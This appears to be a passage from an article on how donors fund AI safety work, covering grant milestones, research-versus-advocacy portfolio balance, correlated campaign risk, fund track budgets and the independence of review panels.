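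Stopping too early could waste the work, because a bill that fails one year may pass the next, as California's second attempt did. The funder can agree beforehand on what would justify another try. Milestones should also be hard to reach without real progress. Green-Lowe suggested asking policy researchers which officials they had spoken to that month, and whether any had promised to sponsor a bill or raise a question at a hearing. Those promises are better evidence of progress than the number of meetings.

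A large funder has good reason to spread money over a portfolio of approaches when returns diminish, because the first million dollars for advocacy may achieve more than the hundredth million for research. A small donor should look at the whole field's portfolio instead of splitting each gift. If the field spends $800 million on research and $100 million on advocacy, and the donor thinks the right ratio is three dollars for research to every one for advocacy, the whole gift should go to advocacy.

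Spreading money reduces risk only if the projects don't all depend on the same events. If twenty campaigns each have a 5% chance of success and their results are independent, there is a 36% chance that all of them fail. But their results might all depend on Congress. If there is a 50% chance that Congress will reject every bill, and each campaign has a 10% chance of success otherwise, the average chance of success is still 5% but the chance that all fail rises to 56%. Funding campaigns in several states or countries would help, as would combining them with research that doesn't depend on legislators' support.

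Plans for dividing the money can also fail. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund divided its main round into three tracks. It expected to recommend $2 million to $4 million in its Freedom Track but recommended about $31 million, more than in either of the other tracks. Better applications may explain the difference, but a funder that wants a particular balance should set limits before it sees the applications.

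Independent review can catch errors that a funder shares with its grantees. Averaging four reviewers' scores roughly halves the typical error if their errors are unrelated and similar in size, but it may hardly help if all four rely on the same founder's account. Reviewers also need time. Zvi spent well over the required hours reviewing for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but still could not seriously investigate every promising applicant.

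The fund now asks a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on grants whose possible harms are in dispute. Manifund reports that the panel was asked to review 30 to 35 proposals, but that it can't approve or veto any of them. Only four members have been publicly named, and three of those are AI safety organisations that may work with or compete with the applicants. Naming the other five and publishing each member's ties to applicants would help donors judge how independent the advice is.
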